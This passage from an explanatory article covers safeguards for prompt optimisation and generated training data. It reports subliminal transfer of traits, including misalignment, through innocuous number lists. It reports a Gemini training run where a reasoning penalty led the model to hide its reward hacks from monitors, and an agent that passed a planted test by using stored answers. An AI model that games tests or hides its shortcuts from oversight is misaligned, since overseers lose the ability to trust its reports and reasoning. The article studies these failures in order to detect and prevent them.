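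Better filters check the steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) targets flaws behind correct answers, including logical errors, invented facts, and missing or redundant steps. Its method compares many attempts at the same question, keeps the steps that most of them share and drops the unusual ones. This works for scattered errors, which rarely appear in most attempts. It would not help with renewal, because every attempt made under prompt D would contain the same false step.

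### Forge and the checking of new cases

Generated data can be good without a person reading all of it. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) presents Forge, an optimiser that improves a prompt and its training cases together. Forge searches much as GEPA does, and also files each failure under a general description. For example, one agent followed five of the six musicians it should have, and accepted two of ten payment requests. Forge filed both failures as reading only the first page of results.

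When the validation score stops rising, a model writes new cases aimed at these weaknesses. The cases test the same requirement in a new setting, change one condition so that a different answer becomes correct, describe a situation where the obvious fix would be wrong, or add distractions. A separate agent with search tools then checks that each case is valid and tests the intended weakness. Only cases that pass both checks join the training set. The validation set stays fixed, and the model that writes the cases never draws on it.

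With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the solver, Forge raised the average score over eight test sets from 55.7% to 72.2%, while GEPA reached 65.3%. Prompt search alone reached 64.2%, and adding cases generated from randomly chosen training cases lowered this to 62.4%. Aiming the new cases at recorded failures instead raised the average to 68.2%, and adding the four kinds of variation brought it to 72.2%.

The new cases also helped when Yuan and Qian used them to train weights. Adding them to the original data raised accuracy by 8, 4 and 8 points on three test sets with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA was compared with. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per test set, so a four-point gain could easily be luck. But the new cases also improved the results of three other prompt optimisers on the same test sets, in all nine comparisons.

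On the four test sets for which Yuan and Qian give counts, the checking agent accepted 234 of 270 attempts. Of the other 36, 11 were malformed and the agent rejected 25, including 18 as invalid, mostly because the answer was wrong or the evidence incomplete. At least some model-written cases therefore needed removing, but these counts don't show how many bad ones the agent accepted. The comparison also doesn't remove the checking agent alone, so its share of the gain is unknown.

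Checking new cases does not correct the old ones they come from. One question asked which actor played Marty McFly and co-hosted a particular awards ceremony. The solver answered "Michael J. Fox", but the recorded answer was "Michael Andrew Fox", so Forge logged a failure to give the name in the required form. Most people would say the label was at fault. Forge then wrote new questions about full names and professional names, which at least specified which to give. With the company's labels, Forge would have logged the correct rejection of a renewal clause as a failure and tried to write more renewal clauses marked compliant. A checking agent with access to the purchasing rules should reject those clauses, but one with only the labels would probably accept them.

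### Traits that no reader can see

Forge's checks, like a lawyer's, look for something wrong in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that training data can pass on a trait when there is nothing wrong to see. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random-looking numbers.
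3. A filter drops every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A student, starting as a copy of the same model, trains on the lists without the prompt. Asked for its favourite animal, it says "cat" much more often than before.

The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, and a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment. When Cloud and colleagues gave a model the same kind of data as examples in its context, instead of training it on the data, the trait did not appear. Few-shot examples therefore seem safer than training data in this respect, and testing a dataset in a model's context will not show what training on it would do.

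Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that this experiment is a special case of context distillation in which the questions are unrelated to the prompt. A company that distils a prompt into a model may therefore transfer more of the prompt than the task requires.

Filtering for right answers does not prevent this. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models biased towards a particular animal solve school mathematics problems, then removed every solution that had a wrong answer or mentioned the animal. Across five small models, training on the remaining solutions raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, while training on an unbiased teacher's solutions lowered it by 0.2. Most of the average rise came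 from Gemma-3-4B, which rose by 13.3 points, while the other four models rose by an average of 0.8.

Skills can also pass through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. A student model trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a biased LLM judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Some traits passed to the student even though it saw none of the judge's text. Others did not, and the results varied from student to student.

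### When subliminal learning occurs

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed between copies of the same base model but not between independently trained models. Later experiments have found transfer under looser conditions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) paired many small teacher and student models and trained each student on number lists written by its teacher. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student was more likely to name the teacher's favoured animal than every control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

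| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

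Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. STaR and prompt distillation normally train a model on its own output, so the stronger transfer applies to them.

Researchers disagree about how easily the effect arises. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with an empty one, close to the 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. Even if Nief and colleagues are right about larger models, the effect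 could still arise in this kind of work, where LoRA is a common choice. *Generative Prompt Internalization*, for instance, uses a version of LoRA to train a separate addition for each prompt.

Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on the kind of trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed shift added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar shift. Prompts that a single shift could not imitate did not pass on their traits. This suggests that unrelated data would be unlikely to pass on a specific rule about renewal clauses, but might pass on a general leaning, such as leniency towards suppliers. None of these experiments tested a rule of that sort.

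### Finding the trait without reading the data

Reading more of the number lists would not help much, because much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears across thousands of lists, and no single list contains anything for a reader to notice. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn to match how often the teacher used each number. Pythia models trained on these artificial lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo models acquired only 5% to 36%.

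Hu and colleagues recover the trait by searching for the prompt that best explains the data. If $s^{*}$ is the teacher's prompt, the average loss of the original model under another prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x, s^{*})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x, s)\big).$$

The second term measures how much the model's answers under $s$ differ from the teacher's, and is zero when $s = s^{*}$. In principle, the prompt with the lowest loss is the one that produced the data.

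Their method, SALVE, first trains a soft prompt on the data, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On lists from teacher models with a preference for one of four animals, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The optimiser OPRO, which used GPT-5.4-mini to read examples from the data and propose prompts, never named it. For the cat data, it suggested "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver", which fairly describes what a person would see. SALVE needs access to the model's weights, and it was less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its trait without a prompt. But a company with an open model can use it to check for traits that people would miss by reading the data.

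Yanagisawa and colleagues also reduced the transfer during training by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty was strong at first and then faded to zero. On the mathematics data, it cut the average rise in naming the animal from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the gain in mathematics was almost unchanged, at 22.2 points instead of 23.0. However, Llama-3-8B's gain in mathematics was about seven points smaller with the penalty.

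### Tests that models wrote

Once the weights have changed, a company has to rely on testing, and models can write the tests too. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used models to generate 154 sets of questions about behaviour, such as whether a model repeats a user's opinions back to them. Paid workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

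Rating questions one at a time cannot show what a whole set leaves out. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, found that model-written questions had problems with structure and formatting, and that models responded to them differently than to questions written by people. Developers have since moved towards tools such as Anthropic's Petri (2025), in which an agent holds long simulated conversations with the model and a judge scores the transcripts, so that people can read the worst ones. The generator's errors remain a problem with any of these tools. If the company had a model write and label its test clauses under prompt D, the test would mark a student correct for accepting automatic renewal.

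### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A trained model's written reasoning is one of the few texts left for people to read, and training can make that misleading too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who monitored only those words would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

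The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking also became 26% more common, according to the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801.

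This was a small run, and none of Google's products used the resulting model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the first model stopped mentioning them. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

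## Approving, recording and rechecking an optimised prompt

A company can withdraw a bad prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, if it kept the previous version and notices the problem. Whether it does either depends on how it introduced the prompt.

### From search to release

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, so that people read only the candidates that have passed everything else. At the contract company, the sequence could be:

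1. A program checks the candidate's form. It confirms that the solver still returns one of the two exact strings, counts the changes, and looks for text copied from the cases.
2. A model with access to the purchasing rules flags any new sentence that the rules do not support.
3. The company runs the full test on held-out clauses and lists the answers that changed.
4. A lawyer reads the prompt and the changed answers. If the lawyer edits anything, the candidate goes back to step 1.
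5. The company uses the new prompt for a share of incoming clauses and keeps the old one ready.

Edited prompts need retesting because a sensible correction can fail. Wahi describes an agent that timed out on four cases because it kept trying to open files without the tools to do so. A new instruction not to use file tools fixed only two of them. The instruction came at the end of a section that began with an order to read a file, and the agent acted on that order first. Moving the new instruction to the top and saying that it took priority fixed all four cases. A lawyer who finds a false sentence in a prompt should therefore delete it rather than add a correction further down.

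Going back to an old prompt also requires the model it was tested with. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), companies have had to replace a proprietary model roughly every 12 months. Once the provider shuts a model down, the company can no longer restore the combination it tested.

### Wahi's safeguards

After the failures described earlier, Wahi rebuilt the optimiser so that no component could both propose a change and apply it. A critic diagnoses failures but may not suggest wording. A second model drafts the edits, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews them. None of the three has tools or any record of earlier rounds. A coordinating agent, the orchestrator, runs the tests and applies the edits.

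Before the Teacher sees an edit, fixed checks reject it if it does any of the following:

- adds more than one example;
- changes more than two instructions, or five if the critic has called for a restructuring;
- tells the solver to open files, browse or run commands;
- breaks the prompt's structure or changes its output format.

The Teacher cannot overrule these checks. If it approves an edit that has passed them, the orchestrator applies the edit, runs the training cases again, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls.

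The orchestrator also sets aside a fixed group of test cases at the start. The other components never see these cases, and the orchestrator sees only the overall pass rate. Most of these test sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Tests this small can detect only large drops in performance.

The last safeguard is to plant a test case that no honest answer can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. An accidental case of this kind, about a full stop, revealed the use of stored answers. The planted case should be among those the reflector never reads. Otherwise, the reflector will receive it as a failure and may write a rule to fit it, such as one about full stops.

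In about fifty rounds of optimisation, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the solver to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed the planted case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate. That is about one in eight of its approvals if every round ended with an applied edit, and a larger share if some did not. One of the six cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The only set with a reported starting rate of 88.9% had nine cases, so the solver probably went from eight right answers to three. Repeated runs usually differed by far less, so the edit almost certainly caused the drop. The Teacher can judge whether an edit reads well, but it can't predict how the edit will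 affect the solver's answers.

The other counts are less informative. The two edits with too many examples may have followed the rules given to their author, which allowed three examples, while the fixed check allowed only one. Wahi also does not compare the system with one that lacks these safeguards, so the counts measure what the checks stopped but not how much they improved the final prompts.

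Prompt D would probably pass all these checks. It adds two sentences and no examples, leaves the output format alone, and raises the score on both the training and test cases. The Teacher is supposed to check whether a rule would still be right if every case were replaced, but "Automatic renewal is acceptable" sounds like a rule that would. A reviewer would need the purchasing rules to see that it is false.

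### What human reading adds to the cost

Wahi recorded the tokens used in each part of one round on a set of 100 cases. Diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while evaluation took about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many. The round lasted 14 minutes, and no safeguard stopped anything.

At an assumed price of €1 per million tokens, each round's evaluation would cost €45, and its diagnosis, editing and review less than two cents together, so there would be no point in saving money on the reviewing model. A lawyer who charges €150 an hour and reads for 20 minutes costs €50. Over five rounds, evaluation would cost €225. Having the lawyer read every round's edit would add €250, more than doubling the bill, while having them read only the finished prompt would add €50, or 22%.

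Many searches cost less than this one, and some may cost less than the lawyer's reading. But each unwanted renewal costs the company €5,000, which would pay for a hundred such readings. The lawyer's time is scarcer than the money, which is a reason to save it for the version that might go into use.

### New solvers and new kinds of input

An unedited prompt can stop working well after its release if the model it runs on is replaced. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles, then tried the best prompt from each of seven models on other models. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. A prompt from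 Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised accuracy on all seven models it was transferred to, by between 0.2 and 3.1 points.

Other results are also mixed. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3. These usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts between 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. A company can't use these results to predict how its own prompt will do on a new model.

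Upgrading to a better model can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept the prompt fixed while replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5. The newer model was more accurate overall but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older one had judged correctly. If the contract company's solver were right on 2,700 of 3,000 clauses a year, the same rate would mean about 154 new mistakes. With a different prompt, the rate was much higher for nearly all the model families tested. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a way to predict which cases would go wrong and found none that works everywhere. The company therefore has to run its full test again and read the changed answers.

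A provider may change a hosted model without renaming it. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed the model, but a single failure could also come from normal variation in the model's answers. Running the same 50 clauses every week would help distinguish the two, because the effect of a real change should persist.

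Inputs can also change. Lesort and colleagues had their models play against a strong chess program from ten starting positions. Optimisation had raised Flash Lite's puzzle accuracy by 7.6 points, but in these games its average move worsened its position by 0.53 pawns, compared with 0.56 before optimisation, a difference well within chance. The contract company could have the same problem if it tuned a prompt on single clauses and then gave the solver whole contracts, where a right to cancel on page nine can make a renewal clause on page two acceptable.

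### Sensitivity to paraphrase

People also reword prompts after release, often without meaning to change anything. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, measured how rewording affects answers to questions about medical records, such as which type of multiple sclerosis a note describes. They had a model paraphrase each prompt and calculated the flip rate, the share of answers that changed. Prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates, so a good test score does not show that a prompt's answers will stay the same after rewording.

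The researchers then ran a search that maximised

$$J(P) = \lambda_{\text{perf}}\,F(P) + \lambda_{\text{stab}}\,S(P),$$

where $F$ is accuracy and $S$ is the flip rate with a minus sign. They compared equal weights with a search for accuracy alone, using three models on three tasks. Including stability lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations. On average, it fell from 20.8% to 13.4%, while accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%.

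Llama 4 Maverick had the largest improvement in flip rate, from 30.9% to 3.6% on a yes-or-no task, but this result is also the most suspicious because accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. A prompt that made the solver answer "yes" every time would have a flip rate of zero, so a search can lower the flip rate by making the answers depend less on the record. The flip rate is safer as a check before release than as a target for the search. Century Health, the researchers' company, now uses it this way and gives prompts with high flip rates a further review. The contract company could do the same with three paraphrases and send the clauses whose answers flip to a lawyer.

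### Records of prompt changes

A reviewer can check a change much faster with a record of why it was made, but such records are often missing. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Only 204 of the 931 accompanying messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Of those, 142 contained only a generic phrase such as "Update prompts", so just 7% of all the messages gave any detail.

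Some of the changes introduced contradictions. One developer told a model to write code 150 lines at a time but left in a later line that asked for the next 400. A model flagged 205 changes as possibly inconsistent, and two of the researchers confirmed 15. A reviewing model can reduce how much people have to read, but most of its warnings may be false alarms. Only seven of the 101 projects that had documented a prompt change had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could use.

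Large companies' products do somewhat better. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, traced changes to the built-in instructions of four open-source coding agents. They found a reason for the new instructions themselves in 48% of the changes, and a reason only for the accompanying software change in another 42%. Review before merging seems to help. Of the changes that skipped a pull request (a request for colleagues to approve a change), 38% had no stated reason, compared with 7% of those that went through one. The two studies counted different things, so they do not show that habits improved between 2024 and 2026.

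An optimiser can keep a better record than the people who wrote most of the prompts in these studies, because it already has the failures that led to each edit and the scores before and after. For every round, Wahi's system logs these scores, the decisions on the edit and the reasons for them. The reflector's explanation may be wrong, as earlier examples showed, so the log should also name the cases behind each edit and the person who approved it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping prompts under version control with a reason for every change, because small fixes can add up to a large change in a system's behaviour.

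### How well people review machine-written text

A reader can sign the log and still have missed an error. People tend to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The best measurements of this bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

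Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those with optional access to a version of ChatGPT with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who got error-free advice. Reviewing a draft is closer to approving a prompt, and in a 2025 study summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed an average of two thirds of the faulty replies that a model had drafted to patients.

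By contrast, *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes made by speech recognition. Someone checking a transcript can compare it with what the speaker said, whereas a radiologist given a wrong suggestion has only an ambiguous image and their own judgement. If that explains the difference, reviewers of prompts should do much better with the purchasing rules open beside them. The same review warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. A lawyer can check for them by going through the purchasing rules and looking for each one in the prompt.

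None of these studies involved prompts, and doctors under time pressure may miss more than a lawyer with a quiet half hour. But longer prompts will be harder to check. Paixão and colleagues found that the coding agent Qwen Code sends its model about 125,000 characters before the user has asked for anything. Just reading that much text at an ordinary pace, without checking any of its claims, would take roughly an hour and a half.

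If each reader independently finds a third of the errors, two readers will find 56% and three will find 70%. In practice they will usually find fewer, because readers tend to miss the same plausible sentences. It is better to have the lawyer judge the clause behind each changed answer before seeing the solver's answer under either prompt than to add a second reader. The company can also test how well its readers find errors by adding three false rules to a copy of the prompt and counting how many they catch.

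### How much to read

The amount of reading should depend on how serious a mistake would be and whether it would show up in the score. No study has tested such a scale, so the amounts in the table are rough suggestions. As noted earlier, finding no errors in sixty cases puts the error rate below about 5%. The contract company belongs in the bottom row because nobody checks the clauses its solver accepts, and unwanted renewals are expensive. Its labels come from a single lawyer, so it also belongs in the right-hand column until a second lawyer has relabelled the test clauses.

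| Cost of a mistake | Scorer agrees with independent human labels | Scorer checked on a few cases | Scorer unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, and users notice it | Skim the changes to the prompt | Read the changes and 20 changed answers | Read the whole prompt and 60 cases with their labels |
| Moderate, and a later check catches most | Read every change and the changed answers | Check the whole prompt against its sources, and read every changed answer | Do the same, and read 60 cases with their labels before the search |
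| Large, or hard to reverse | Two people check the whole prompt, every changed answer and the rare types of case | Do the same, and read a fresh sample of outputs every month | Do not release the prompt until somebody has checked the scorer |
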